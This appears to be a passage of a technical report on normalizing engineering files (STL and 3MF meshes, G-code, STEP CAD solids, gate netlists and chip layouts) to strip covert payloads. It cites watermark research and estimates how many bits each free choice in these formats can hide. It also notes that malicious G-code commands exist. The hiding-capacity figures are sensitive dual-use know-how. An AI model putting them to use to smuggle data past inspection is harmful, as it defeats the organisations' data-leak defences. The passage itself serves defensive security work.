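To remove data from the shape itself, a normalizer has to change the shape. Research on watermarks provides useful measurements of this, because someone trying to remove an owner's mark acts as a normalizer. *Steganalysis of 3D Objects Using Statistics of Local Feature Sets* (2017) distinguishes watermarks, short codes made to survive changes, from steganography, which carries larger payloads without that protection. A conversion that destroys robust watermarks will therefore probably destroy most ordinary payloads too.

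Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Mesh Watermark*, compared methods that write to the least significant bits with methods based on neural networks. They hid 8-bit messages in meshes and added random noise to the coordinates. The two least-significant-bit methods got 96 and 98 percent of message bits right before the noise, but both got only 50 percent afterward, which is no better than guessing. The two neural network methods still got 91 percent right after the noise.

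In *Mesh Watermark Removal Attack and Mitigation*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested stronger conversions on 48-bit watermarks made with three hand-designed methods and two based on neural networks. They counted a watermark as removed if fewer than 31 bits were still correct. They measured damage to the shape by the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between any point on one surface and the nearest point on the other. The table converts this distance to millimetres for a part 100 mm across.

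| Conversion | Hand-designed marks removed | Neural marks removed | Surface error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random noise | 98% | 0.1–0.2% | 1.1 mm |
| Round coordinates to 6 bits | 91–95% | 0–5% | 0.7–0.8 mm |
| Smooth the surface | 99–100% | 5–15% | 5.4–5.9 mm |
| Remesh | 100% | 100% | 0.25–0.3 mm |
| Rebuild from distances | 100% | 100% | 0.15–0.2 mm |

Remeshing splits, merges and flips the edges of the triangles, spaces the points more evenly and moves them back onto the old surface. Rebuilding replaces all the triangles. The program first fits a function that gives the distance from any point in space to the surface, with opposite signs inside and outside. The marching cubes algorithm then goes through a grid of small cells and draws new triangles where the distance is zero.

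These two conversions removed every mark with the least damage because all five methods tie their marks to particular points or triangles, which the new mesh does not have. Rounding, noise and smoothing move the points but keep the connections between them.

Six-bit rounding in this test gave only 64 levels across the part, or steps of about 1.6 mm, yet nearly all of the neural marks survived. Rounding to 0.01 mm would hardly affect them. But at the same scale, one method moves the surface by up to 3 mm and the other by up to 9 mm, which an inspector would notice on a part with a tolerance of ±0.05 mm.

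That tolerance is also hard for the normalizer to meet. Even the most accurate conversion in the table can move the surface by three times the permitted distance. A finer grid should reduce the error but produces more triangles. In the remeshing test, the target edge length was half the original, which makes about four times as many facets. The test models also came from general collections of 3D shapes and scans, so the results give little indication of how well a bearing seat would keep its shape.

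Some information can get through even when the removal rate is 100 percent. A mark with 30 of its 48 bits correct counts as removed, but it could still carry about 2 bits of information if the errors are independent. That matters only to someone who can send many files.

Zhu and colleagues also built a watermark called FuncMark that is part of the shape and doesn't depend on the triangles. Remeshing removed it from only 0.1 percent of meshes and rebuilding from 0.3 percent. On the 100 mm part, FuncMark deliberately moves the surface by about 0.05 mm, although the marked mesh can differ from the original by up to 0.2 mm in total. Before any conversion, 95.7 percent of its bits were correct, enough for about 36 bits of information per mesh, so eight meshes could carry a 256-bit key.

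A comparison with the original might expose someone who used this method to tamper with the bracket, but the design's author could include the same small deviations from the start. Remeshing therefore defends well against data stored in the triangles but poorly against data stored in the shape.

### Choosing a conversion for engineering parts

Rebuilding a mesh is a routine repair in computer graphics. *Hunyuan3D 2.1* (2025), a system that generates 3D models from images, uses a distance grid and marching cubes to turn defective meshes into closed surfaces. On a mechanical part, the same process can blunt sharp edges and lose walls thinner than a grid cell.

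Some shapes are also meant to stay open. *Fishbone* (2026) describes 3D editing software that repairs cracks in solid objects but skips this step for sheets, fins and leaves, to preserve their real edges. It also scales every mesh to fit a standard-size box. This is convenient in graphics but would ruin an STL file of a bracket, because the format doesn't record units and the coordinates are the only record of the part's size.

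For parts with tight tolerances, rounding vertex coordinates is usually the safest lossy conversion. STL repeats a vertex's coordinates in every facet that uses it, about six times on average. Identical copies round to the same value, so neighbouring facets stay attached, whereas moving each facet separately could open gaps between them.

Rounding can widen the gap between almost identical copies of a point. If a coordinate is 1.00499 in one facet and 1.00501 in the next, rounding to 0.01 mm turns an invisible crack into a 0.01 mm gap. The normalizer should first merge points that are nearly in the same place, as *Fishbone* does for points within a millionth of a unit. It can then round the coordinates, delete facets that have collapsed to a line or a point, and check that the surface is still closed.

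As with table rows, the program must round before sorting, so it divides the flat faces again and sorts the facets last. Rounding may leave a tilted face slightly uneven, so the program needs a small tolerance when deciding which facets lie in the same plane.

### 3MF files

3MF is a newer format that can also store units, colours, materials and several objects in one file. It uses the same packaging rules as Word and Excel files, so it is a ZIP archive that contains mostly XML. A normalizer has to clean both the archive and the XML, as it would for an office document. The archive can also contain files that aren't part of the model.

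Unlike STL, 3MF lists each point once and refers to it by number in the facets. The points can be listed in any order, so their order can also carry hidden data, about 370 kilobytes for the statue's 184,000 points. The normalizer should sort the points by their coordinates, update the numbers in the facets and then sort the facets.

In *Security Analysis of the 3MF Data Format*, Rossel, Mladenov and Somorovsky (2023) ran 352 security tests on 20 programs that open 3MF files. The tests were attempts to steal data, crash or freeze a program, or make different programs show different models from the same file. Sixteen of the 20 programs were vulnerable to at least one attack.

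These tests did not look for covert payloads, but the disagreements between programs affect any normalizer that has to pick out the main model in an archive. An index in the archive names that model. Cura and Slic3r ignored the index and loaded the model from its usual location. Seven other programs loaded model files that were not listed in the index. An engineer might therefore approve a bracket in one program while the normalizer takes a different part from the same archive and passes it on in a clean file.

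The safest course is to reject archives with more than one main model. For other archives, the normalizer can write a new archive with a single model in the usual location, where all the programs should find it. Rossel and colleagues also found programs that ignored the file's units or the instructions for positioning each object. The normalizer can apply those instructions to the coordinates and write everything in millimetres, which avoids both problems except in programs that ignore units and assume inches, which will still get the size wrong.

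The normalizer also needs a limit on how large a model can become, since one 89-kilobyte test file used repeated references to describe 2.58 million facets. One 3MF extension permits encryption, and a normalizer can't clean data it can't read, so encrypted models need a separate decision. Converting everything to STL would avoid much of this complexity, but the recipient would lose the units, colours and materials.

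### Slicing the mesh again

A company that only needs a printed object can send the printer commands instead of the mesh. The slicer cuts the model into layers, perhaps 0.2 mm thick, and calculates a path for the print head in each one. This discards the mesh's facet order, starting corners and normals. The print is as accurate as one made from the mesh, but the recipient can't easily edit the design or use a different type of printer.

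Neither of the two watermark comparisons tested re-slicing, so they give no removal rate to compare with those in the table. Some evidence suggests that shape-based marks can survive it. Yampolskiy and colleagues describe a watermark by Hou and colleagues that can be recovered from the printed object, using the visible layers to work out how the object was oriented. A mark that survives printing must also survive slicing. This one works only if the model keeps its original printing direction, so a normalizer can easily disrupt it by rotating the model if the part's strength doesn't depend on that direction.

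The choice of slicer settings can also carry hidden data. *Ubiquitous Metadata* (2024) presents G-ID, a system that varies these settings to give each printed copy its own identity while leaving the surface intact. The company should therefore slice the cleaned mesh itself, using fixed settings rather than the sender's.

### Printer command files

Most slicers for plastic printers write their commands in G-code. A line such as `G1 X20 Y10 E0.5` makes the printer move in a straight line to a point while feeding out plastic. The file can contain comments and more digits than the motors can use. Someone can also split a straight move in two, start a closed outline at a different point or print separate regions of a layer in another order.

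Printers also keep some settings, such as speed, from one command to the next. Each line can therefore repeat the current speed or leave it out, with the same result. In a file of a million moves, that choice alone can carry a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

A complete G-code parser is hard to write because manufacturers add their own commands, sometimes without documenting them. In *Security Implications of Malicious G-Codes in 3D Printing*, Rossel, Mladenov and colleagues examined 593 commands and judged 278 of them potentially malicious, because an attacker could use them to leak information, disable the printer or spoil a print. Of those 278 commands, 162 appeared in no G-code file on the sharing website Thingiverse, and 210 were not used by slicers.

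A normalizer can therefore allow only the commands that the company's own slicer uses and reject the rest with little inconvenience. Rossel and colleagues suggest that manufacturers disable dangerous commands that are rarely used, and that operators reset the printer before each job because some settings changes persist. They also published a scanner that reports risky commands in a file.

These measures protect the printer, but a sender can still hide a payload in the coordinates of G1 move commands, just as in those of a mesh. These coordinates are the most useful hiding place, and the company can't ban G1 because printing requires it. If the mesh is available, the company should discard the sender's G-code, clean the mesh and slice it again.

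If only the G-code exists, a normalizer can trace the path of the print head, round each position and rewrite the moves in a standard form. It can also choose new starting points for the outlines and a new order for the regions. New starting points may move the visible seam to a surface that has to seal or slide, and a new order may change how long each region cools before the next layer covers it.

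## Re-exporting CAD solids

A CAD solid describes a round hole exactly, as part of a cylinder with an axis and a radius, whereas a triangle mesh approximates it with a ring of flat facets. The solid uses a boundary representation (B-rep), which lists the faces that enclose the material, the edges where faces meet and the points where edges end. According to *Trivariate Spline Representations for Computer Aided Design and Additive Manufacturing* (2018), the usual surface types are planes, spheres, cones, cylinders, tori (ring shapes) and NURBS, a flexible type for free-form surfaces.

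A CAD program's own files often hold a construction history and annotations as well. The history records the steps that built the part, so an engineer can change one step and have the program recalculate the rest. Annotations attach tolerances and notes to particular faces. Both can carry hidden data. If the designer could have added ten holes in any order, the order recorded in the history can encode log₂(10!), or about 22 bits.

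### Free choices in a STEP file

Companies that use different CAD programs usually exchange solids in STEP, the informal name for the standard ISO 10303. Its AP242 version can carry machine-readable annotations as well as shapes. A STEP file has a header for metadata such as the author and a data section for the geometry, as *STEP-LLM* (2026) describes. The data section consists of numbered lines called entities. These five define a flat surface 5 mm above the origin:

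```
#10=CARTESIAN_POINT('',(0.,0.,5.));
#11=DIRECTION('',(0.,0.,1.));
#12=DIRECTION('',(1.,0.,0.));
#13=AXIS2_PLACEMENT_3D('',#10,#11,#12);
#14=PLANE('',#13);
```

The numbers are only labels that let one entity refer to another. The empty quotation marks can hold optional names. Entity #11 gives the direction the plane faces, and #12 gives the direction of the plane's internal grid. Turning that grid doesn't change the plane, so whoever writes the file can choose any angle.

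We found no published measurement of the covert capacity of STEP files. The estimates in the table are derived from the file format and assume a part with 400 flat, four-sided faces, which takes roughly 10,000 entities.

| Free choice | Options | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering of the entities | 10,000! | 14.8 kB |
| Order of the lines | 10,000! | 14.8 kB |
| Gaps in the numbering, up to #1000000 | which 10,000 numbers to use | 10.1 kB |
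| Direction of each plane's grid, to 0.001° | 360,000 per face | 0.9 kB |
| Order in which the solid lists its faces | 400! | 0.4 kB |
| Starting edge of each face's outline | 4 per face | 0.1 kB |
| Direction of each edge's curve | 2 per edge | 0.1 kB |
| Header text and entity names | any text | no fixed limit |

Even without the header and names, these choices could hold about 41 kilobytes, more than the archive in the statue.

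The entity numbering in the first row can carry about 118,000 bits, as much as the order of 10,000 table rows. Canonical renumbering removes all of these bits without changing the part, because it allows only one way to number the entities. The program starts from the entity that represents the product, follows the references in a fixed order and numbers each entity when it first reaches it. It then writes the lines in numerical order, which also removes the payload in the next two rows.

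The fixed order must not depend on the sender's file. For example, the solid's list of faces has no meaningful order, so the program should sort the faces by their geometry before following the references. It should also merge identical entities and drop unused ones. A program that only follows references outward from the product would lose colours and annotations, because they refer to the shape, not the other way round.

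Software can also divide the same surface into faces in different ways. *Model Based product Definition for improved transfer of tolerance information* (Bijnens, 2024) shows a cylinder stored as one face with a seam, one face without a seam, and two halves. If the seam's position doesn't matter and the file records it to 0.001°, the choice of position can carry 18.5 bits of hidden data.

*STEP-Parts* (2026) presents software that undoes such divisions to prepare training data for machine learning. The software groups neighbouring faces that have the same surface type and meet almost smoothly. A normalizer would need a stricter rule, because two cylinders with different radii can meet smoothly. It should merge faces only if they lie on the same surface, and then place any seam by a fixed rule.

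### Control points and knots

NURBS (non-uniform rational B-splines) describe a curve with control points, weights and knots. The control points pull the curve into shape, and the weights set how strongly each one pulls. The knots are a list of numbers in ascending order that mark where the pieces of the curve meet. A NURBS surface works the same way with a grid of control points.

One shape can have many such descriptions. A straight 10 mm edge needs only two control points, one at each end, but a program can add a third anywhere between them. If the third is at 4 mm, the position along the edge is 8u(1 − u) + 10u², where the parameter u runs from 0 to 1. The position still goes from 0 to 10 mm without turning back, so the edge is the same and only the spacing of the u values along it has changed. If the file records positions to 0.001 mm, the third point has 10,001 possible positions, so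 it can carry 13.3 bits.

Ohbuchi and Masuda, in *Managing CAD Data as a Multimedia Data Type Using Digital Watermarking*, tested two ways to use this freedom to store a watermark. The first changes the knots and weights but keeps the exact shape and the same amount of data. It stored 8 bits in one curve and 16 in one surface, and another change of the same kind erases it. The second adds extra knots, which makes room for a larger watermark and is harder to undo. They expect that any attempt to remove those knots would change the shape very slightly, which they think owners of exact CAD models wouldn't accept.

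That protection is weak against a normalizer that can change the part within a tolerance. Removing a redundant knot doesn't change the shape in exact arithmetic, so the normalizer mainly needs enough tolerance to cover rounding errors.

Some surfaces, however, depend on how their curves are parameterized. A ruled surface, for example, joins points with the same parameter value on two curves, so reparameterizing one curve changes the surface. The normalizer has to convert such a surface to an explicit NURBS surface before it standardizes the curves.

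### Saving the file again in the same program

The mildest re-export is to open the file in the program that made it and save it again. The program usually writes its own header and renumbers the entities, and it is unlikely to keep data it never loaded. But the new numbering may follow the order in which the program read the faces, so canonical renumbering is still necessary afterwards. Names, face divisions and surface parameterization can survive, as can the construction history if the program saves in its own format.

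The most direct evidence comes from Salamon's 2011 watermarking thesis, *Information Hiding in Boundary Representation Geometric Models*. Salamon hid text in the orientation of each face's internal grid, at about one character per face. This didn't change the shape, and it didn't change the file size apart from a removable side effect. The text survived completely when Salamon loaded the models into Autodesk Inventor, converted them to Inventor's own format, compressed them and moved them around. It also survived healing, a routine repair that closes small gaps between faces, except in one model that the software failed to read afterwards.

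The method couldn't mark every type of face. In the most complex group of test models, which averaged 173 faces, it marked 48 percent of the faces, or roughly 80 per model. A 256-bit key written in hexadecimal takes 64 characters, so one such part could carry the key through an ordinary re-save. The recipient would need the original model for comparison, which an accomplice might well have.

A normalizer can erase this channel directly by setting every grid to a standard orientation. An inspector may also be able to see it in a viewer that draws the grid lines on each face.

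### Translating through a second geometry kernel

A stronger conversion exports the part to STEP and loads it into a program with a different geometry kernel, the software that calculates faces and edges. Ordinary STEP exports contain the finished shape without its construction history, so anything hidden in the history is removed, but the engineer can no longer edit the part by changing an earlier step. The second kernel may also divide faces and represent surfaces differently.

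Re-exporting a solid may also leave hidden text intact. When Salamon exported marked models and loaded them back, STEP erased the text on flat faces but not on cylinders. IGES, an older exchange format, did the reverse. Salamon attributes this to the translators' developers, because the standards let them choose how to represent a surface. Some translators convert every surface to NURBS, while others keep planes and cylinders as they are. A defender would therefore have to test each translator and retest it after every update.

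Translation also changes dimensions slightly. In a 2018 study that Bijnens summarizes, the largest error was 0.155 micrometres for simple shapes such as planes and cylinders. For free-form surfaces, the errors ranged from 3.2 to 21.4 micrometres. A bearing seat is a cylinder, so the error would be at most 3 percent of its ±0.005 mm tolerance. On a free-form surface with a tolerance of ±0.05 mm, the error could reach 43 percent of the tolerance.

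Because translation reproduces simple shapes accurately, it also preserves a payload hidden in their dimensions. If a dimension may vary by ±0.05 mm and translation moves it by at most 0.155 micrometres, the recipient can still distinguish about 320 values, or 8.3 bits per dimension. The normalizer has to round the dimensions separately to remove these bits.

Very small features can disappear. Bijnens exported a cube with sides of 0.004 mm from four programs: Inventor, CATIA, Siemens NX and PTC Creo. Inventor recorded the model's accuracy as 0.01 mm in its STEP file, and at that accuracy all eight corners would count as the same point. Most imports succeeded anyway because the receiving programs used their own accuracy values instead. The imports failed when CATIA used an internal accuracy of 0.1 mm and when Creo used 0.01 mm.

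A number that every receiving program ignores can also be set freely, so a normalizer should write a fixed value there. The kernel's real accuracy setting matters more, because it determines how closely neighbouring faces must meet for the kernel to treat them as one closed solid. If the setting is too strict, the kernel detects gaps at the edges, and if it is too loose, the kernel merges separate points.

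Some files will not convert. *Better STEP, a format and dataset for boundary representation* (Izadyar, Madduri and Schneider, 2025) shows a model that the open-source kernel OpenCascade could not turn into a mesh. An organisation that converts every file needs a way to handle these failures other than passing the original through, which would defeat the defence.

### Losing annotations and identifiers

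Annotations usually lose the most in translation. AP242 can store an annotation's machine-readable meaning (its representation), such as a diameter of 8 mm with a tolerance of ±0.02 mm on a particular hole, and the lines and text that a person sees (its presentation).

*Measuring the PMI Modeling Capability in CAD Systems* (Cheney and Fischer, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared annotated models with files that three CAD companies and eight makers of translation software made from them. STEP kept nearly 100 percent of the part geometry but only 76 percent of annotation representations, 39 percent of presentations, and 18 percent of saved views, which show a chosen set of annotations from a chosen angle. Every translated model had errors in both meaning and appearance.

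Many of those translators were pre-release versions, so the percentages probably overstate the problem today. NIST's *Download Free CAD Models, STEP Files, and Test Results* notes that an industry forum uses the test models, including a simplified set from 2023, to test AP242 software.

But Bijnens found serious errors in later software. When each of the four programs exported a dimension, read it back and exported it again, only CATIA kept it machine-readable and of the same type. In some of the exchanges, NX turned a linear dimension into a diameter or radius, and Creo turned one into a weld symbol. Re-saving a file through STEP can therefore damage annotations even within one program.

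An annotation's appearance can also carry a payload. Cheney and Fischer treated differences in font, layout, arrowheads and the routing of leader lines as negligible, so all of these can vary freely. A normalizer can keep the machine-readable meaning and redraw the annotation in a standard style. Colours and names need more care, because some companies use colours to encode meaning and names to track inspection requirements.

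Replacing identifiers creates a similar conflict, because it erases anything hidden in them but can break links from other software. Bijnens found that the faces linked to an annotation had new identifiers after a STEP import. The industry is working on identifiers that survive such exchanges, and MBx-IF's *CAx Recommended Practices* lists guidance on them dated March 2026. The 128-bit identifiers of two faces could together carry a 256-bit key. The normalizer can issue new identifiers and keep a private list that matches them to the old ones, but outside partners will still lose their links.

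### Refitting the surfaces

A third approach replaces the original NURBS descriptions. The program samples points on each free-form surface and fits a new surface to them within a set tolerance, using a standard rule to choose the degree, knots and number of control points. This removes extra knots and unusual parameterizations, along with most shape changes too small for the new surface to reproduce.

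Re-exporting a solid can't reliably remove larger changes to its shape. Funk (2006) describes a watermark that is made by moving the control points of a NURBS surface and is robust against conversion to a mesh. An accurate refit of the surface would probably also keep much of such a mark, just as rebuilding a mesh kept marks that were part of its shape.

Refitting can easily damage the joins between faces. If a program fits two neighbouring surfaces separately to within 0.01 mm, their edges can end up 0.02 mm apart. CATIA's normal accuracy is 0.001 mm, so it could treat that gap as an opening in the solid. The program therefore has to fit neighbouring surfaces together or recalculate their shared edges.

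Smoothness is harder to protect, because a small error in position can be a large error in curvature. Suppose a refit gives a flat panel a ripple that deviates 0.01 mm to either side and repeats every 5 mm. The panel stays within a tolerance of ±0.01 mm, but its slope varies by up to 0.7 degrees in each direction, and at the crests it curves as tightly as a cylinder with a radius of 63 mm. On a polished surface, the reflections would look wavy. Funk calls continuity between neighbouring patches designers' major criterion for judging surface quality.

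Planes and cylinders shouldn't go through this process. Bijnens found that Creo didn't recognise a hole described by NURBS-type curves and listed no diameter for it. A normalizer should keep cylindrical holes as cylinders, and convert a hole sent as NURBS back to a cylinder if the difference is within tolerance.

### Rebuilding the part from its dimensions

The strongest conversion makes a new model without copying any geometry from the old file. A person or program reads the part's dimensions, identifies standard features such as holes and rounded edges, and recreates them in a blank model. None of the old numbering, names, history, face divisions or surface descriptions carries over.

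Rebuilding with standard features also removes differences between CAD programs' exports. When Bijnens exported threaded holes to STEP, Creo wrote the thread as a separate surface, while Inventor wrote a plain hole with the thread's minor diameter. A rebuild can replace either version with the same standard threaded hole from a library.

Re-exporting a solid preserves its dimensions, which can carry hidden data. A rectangular plate with four holes has 15 dimensions: the plate's length, width and thickness, and two coordinates and a diameter for each hole. With a tolerance of ±0.05 mm and rounding to 0.01 mm, each dimension can hold 3.3 bits, so a tamperer can hide about 50 bits. Restricting the holes to standard drill sizes could fix the four diameters and leave about 37 bits. By comparison, the plate's original STEP file would have roughly 300 entities, whose numbering alone could hold about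 2,000 bits.

This conversion is already common, though not for security. Cheney and Fischer report that companies often recreate a 3D model from a drawing, especially when an outside supplier does the work. They describe re-entering dimensions by hand as error-prone, and companies have to repeat it after every design change. Much of the industry's investment in annotated models is meant to eliminate this work.

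A rebuilt part can also look correct and still lose its designer's intent. Bijnens gives an example with four threaded holes at the corners of a rectangle. Changing a 60 mm spacing to 40 mm preserves the rectangle if the designer created the holes as a pattern, but not if the designer created them individually. Both models have the same shape before the edit, so the geometry doesn't show which version the designer meant.

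Rebuilding fails most clearly for free-form parts. A short list of dimensions and standard features can't accurately describe a turbine blade, for example, so the realistic options are to refit its surfaces or accept a larger residual capacity for covert payloads.

### Checking the converted part

STEP provides validation properties as a quick check. For a solid, ISO's *Geometric validation property representation* (2004) defines these as the volume, total surface area and centroid (the average position of its material). The sending program can store these values in the file, and the receiving program can recalculate and compare them. Creo writes all three when it exports a solid to STEP, according to PTC's *About Exchanging Validation Properties*.

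The check catches a missing face or a part in the wrong units, but it can miss a misplaced hole. Suppose a plate measures 100 by 60 by 10 mm and has four 6 mm holes through its thickness. If a conversion moves one hole by 0.5 mm, ten times the ±0.05 mm tolerance, the volume and area don't change and the centroid moves by only 0.0024 mm. If the conversion moves two holes by 0.5 mm in opposite directions, all three values stay the same, but the plate won't fit.

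A better check measures the distance between the old and new surfaces at many points and compares each distance with the tolerance there. Annotations need a separate check. Cheney and Fischer's software first matched the faces in the two models, then compared the annotations attached to each set of matched faces, because an annotation's position and appearance can change without changing its meaning. NIST (2021) also offers a free STEP File Analyzer that checks whether a file's annotations and validation properties follow recommended practice, although passing this check doesn't prove they match the original part.

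The normalizer should calculate the validation properties from the geometry instead of copying the sender's values. The plate's volume is about 58,869 mm³. If a receiving program accepts an error of 0.01 percent and the file records six decimal places, the sender can choose among nearly 12 million acceptable volumes, enough to encode 23 bits.

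## Regenerating netlists and chip layouts

A digital circuit is in one respect easier to normalize than a bracket, because its function can be specified exactly. A program can therefore replace every gate and wire in a design and then prove that the new circuit gives the same outputs as the old one for every input.

Zhang, Rajarathnam and colleagues (2024), in *ICMarks*, describe the usual steps from idea to chip. Designers use a language such as Verilog to describe what the chip's registers (small memories) hold and how their contents change from one clock tick to the next. This is called a register-transfer level (RTL) description. Logic synthesis turns it into a netlist of standard cells, which are ready-made gates and registers from a manufacturer's library. Placement then gives each cell a position in a row on the chip, clock-tree synthesis adds buffers that distribute the clock signal,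 and routing draws the metal wires. The file at each stage has its own free choices.

| File | Free choices |
|---|---|
| Hardware description | Comments, names, order of statements, number base, codes for a controller's states |
| Gate netlist | Names of gates and wires, listing order, order of interchangeable inputs, choice of equivalent gates |
| Layout | Positions of cells, registers served by each clock buffer, routes of wires |

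A designer can assign three-bit codes to a controller's five states in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 6,720 ways, so the choice of codes can carry 12.7 bits of hidden data.

### Counting the choices in a five-gate adder

This netlist adds three one-bit numbers, `a`, `b` and `cin`:

```
xor g1 (t1, a, b);
xor g2 (sum, t1, cin);
and g3 (t2, a, b);
and g4 (t3, t1, cin);
or  g5 (cout, t2, t3);
```

Each line gives a gate's type, name, output wire and two inputs, in that order. Anyone can rewrite the file in the following ways without changing the sums.

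| Free choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Names of five gates and three internal wires, eight letters each | 26⁸ per name | 301 |
| Order of the lines | 5! | 6.9 |
| Order of each gate's inputs | 2⁵ | 5.0 |
| Which two numbers the circuit combines first | 3 | 1.6 |
| OR or XOR as the last gate | 2 | 1.0 |

The last row works because OR and XOR differ only when both inputs are 1, which never happens here. If `t2` is 1, then `a` and `b` are both 1, so `t1` is 0 and therefore `t3` is 0.

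The names alone can hold a 256-bit key. In larger circuits, the order in which the cells are listed can also hold a significant amount of data. Kahng and Liu (2026), in *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection*, tested a JPEG encoder with 60,632 cells. The order of that many cells can carry about 876,000 bits, or 109 kilobytes, which is three times the size of the archive in the statue.

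### Regenerating a circuit step by step

A full regeneration has five steps:

1. Rename the gates and wires, and sort the list.
2. Convert the logic to a graph that uses one simple type of gate, and simplify it.
3. Build the circuit again from the cells in the library.
4. Place the cells and route the wires again.
5. Prove that the old and new circuits compute the same function.

For the first step, the program starts at the circuit's named inputs and works towards the outputs. It identifies each gate by its type and the gates that feed it, so the sender's names and line order don't affect the result. The program can merge two gates that have the same type and the same inputs. Registers need an extra rule because their outputs feed back into the logic that sets them. In the adder, renaming and sorting reduce the 315 bits to 2.6.

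Renaming doesn't affect speed or area, but timing constraints and test programs often refer to cells by name, so the normalizer has to translate those files as well. The names of the circuit's external connections must stay the same. A circuit board netlist can also go through this step, but not the next two, because a connector or an amplifier is a specific part that can't be rebuilt from gates.

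The second step commonly uses an and-inverter graph, which contains only two-input AND gates and inverters. An OR gate, for example, becomes an AND gate with inverters on its inputs and output. The program merges identical parts of the graph and looks for ways to make it smaller.

Technology mapping, the third step, turns the graph back into real cells. *Revisit Choice Network for Synthesis and Technology Mapping* (2025) explains that the mapper lists small groups of nodes with a limited number of inputs and matches each group's function to a cell in the library. It then picks groups that cover the whole circuit while keeping area or delay low.

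The fourth step has to start from an empty chip, so nothing carries over from the old positions and routes. The placer should also receive the sorted netlist and a fixed random seed, since it may break ties by the order of cells in its input file.

Reusing the sender's floorplan would weaken this defense. The floorplan fixes the positions of large blocks such as memories, and one of Kahng and Liu's designs has 136 of them. If the blocks were all the same size and any arrangement were acceptable, the choice of which block goes where could carry up to 773 bits. Real designs allow far fewer arrangements, but a careful operator would still generate a new floorplan.

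Regenerating a layout takes a moderate amount of computing time. Kahng and Liu's unmarked flow took between 24 minutes and 3.5 hours per design. The larger drawback is that a fresh run with default settings may not match the quality engineers achieved by tuning the original layout. Zhang and colleagues treat a 0.5 percent degradation in wire length or timing as enough to cancel the benefit of such tuning.

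### Proving that two circuits are equivalent

For the adder, a program can try all eight input combinations. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, so an equivalence checker uses logic instead. It connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs and compares their outputs. A solver then searches for an input that makes any pair of outputs differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

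Checkers usually match each register in the old circuit with one in the new circuit, then compare only the logic between registers. A normalizer that assigns new state codes breaks this matching. The checker must then compare the circuits' behavior over whole sequences of clock ticks, which is much harder. An operator who wants quick proofs may therefore leave the state codes alone and accept that they can carry 12.7 bits of covert data in each five-state controller.

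Some proofs take too long to finish, so the operator needs a fallback, such as a less extensive rewrite of the block. A successful proof covers only the circuit's function, so the new circuit can still be too slow or use too much power. The operator has to measure speed and power after routing, and repeat the proof, because layout tools add buffers and sometimes change cells.

### A canonical form that can grow too large

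A truth table, which lists the outputs for every combination of inputs, is a canonical form for the logic between registers. Every version of the adder has the same eight-row table. But the number of rows doubles with each extra input, so a circuit with 64 inputs would need 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows.

An ordered binary decision diagram is often much smaller. It works like a flowchart that tests the inputs one at a time, always in the same order, and ends at 0 or 1. The program merges identical parts of the flowchart and deletes any test whose result makes no difference. A given function and input order always produce the same diagram, whatever gates the sender used. If a normalizer builds the new circuit from that diagram by a fixed rule, it removes the adder's last 2.6 bits.

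The diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the tests. Take a circuit with 20 pairs of inputs that outputs 1 if both inputs in any pair are 1. A diagram that tests the pairs one after another has 42 nodes. One that tests one input from every pair, then all the others, has about 2.1 million. The normalizer also has to choose the order by a rule that doesn't depend on the sender's file, or the sender could use the order to carry data.

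For multiplication, the diagram grows exponentially with the length of the numbers whatever the variable order, and multipliers are common in chips. A normalizer could cut a large circuit into small blocks and make a diagram for each, but it would base the cuts on the structure of the sender's circuit, so some of the sender's choices would survive.

Rebuilding a circuit from a canonical decision diagram leaves fewer hidden bits but may also increase the chip's area or delay. A circuit made directly from such a diagram is often a poor starting structure, and according to *E-morphic* (2025), a poor starting structure gives a poor mapped circuit even if the mapper uses heuristics or repeated repair.

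### Why practical tools keep part of the old structure

Practical synthesis tools start from the gates they receive and improve them locally. The mapped circuit therefore depends on the input circuit's structure as well as its function, which chip designers call structural bias. *Revisit Choice Network* explains why matching by function only partly solves this. The mapper can recognise a cell however the sender wrote it, but it chooses groups of gates one at a time by local criteria, and early choices determine the overall structure.

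One remedy is to keep several equivalent structures and let the mapper choose among them. *Mixed Structural Choice Operator* (2025) reports that this often reduces the bias, but the alternatives come from an earlier optimization step that has structural limits of its own. The goal of this research is faster and smaller circuits. In a normalizer, the same bias can let hidden data through, because two equivalent inputs can produce different outputs.

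Even a small leak in each part can matter. If the adder's 2.6 bits survived mapping, 100 such adders could carry a 256-bit key. An operator can test for this by writing many equivalent versions of a circuit and counting the different files that the normalizer produces. Four different files would mean at least 2 bits survive, by the output-count bound. A single file would be encouraging, but an untested version could still produce a different one.

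### Early watermarks in chip layouts

Research on circuit watermarks offers the best measurements of what survives. Kahng, Lach and colleagues (2001) explain the basic method in *Constraint-Based Watermarking Techniques for Design IP Protection* with a logic puzzle that has 556 solutions. They turned an owner's signature into 38 extra conditions, which only two of the solutions meet. Someone who solved the puzzle without knowing the signature would have a 0.36 percent chance of picking one of those two. A hider who narrows 556 solutions to 2 conveys 8.1 bits.

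Kahng, Mantik and colleagues applied this method to layouts in *Robust IP Watermarking Methodologies for Physical Design* (1998). Their signature determined whether each selected cell should be in an odd or an even row. They tried to mark 1,792 of a circuit's 12,857 cells and succeeded with 1,740, while the wires became 3.8 percent longer. If the errors were independent, that mark could carry about 1,450 bits, more than five 256-bit keys.

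They then tried to damage their marks by swapping pairs of nearby cells, with one swap for every ten cells in the circuit. In two designs with 56-cell marks, the reported probabilities imply that 53 and 47 cells were still in the right kind of row, down from 55 and 50. The swaps made the wires 27 and 42 percent longer. Random swapping is therefore a bad normalizer, since it lengthens the wires substantially but leaves most of the mark in place.

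Both works concede that someone can remove the mark by solving the placement problem from scratch, but they assume that this is impractical for a thief. It is often practical for the operator of a normalizer, who has the netlist and the tools and doesn't need to preserve a stolen layout.

### Layout watermarks from 2024 to 2026

Newer marks do less damage to the layout. Zhang and colleagues hid 50-bit signatures by keeping a chosen group of cells inside one region and shifting some of them slightly. In their two main sets of test designs, this didn't lengthen the wires on average, while the 1998 row method lengthened them by about 2 percent and adding buffers lengthened them by about 9 percent. In timing tests, adding buffers also worsened the largest delay violation by 10.6 percent. The new method could hide more than 200 bits before wire length rose by 0.5 percent.

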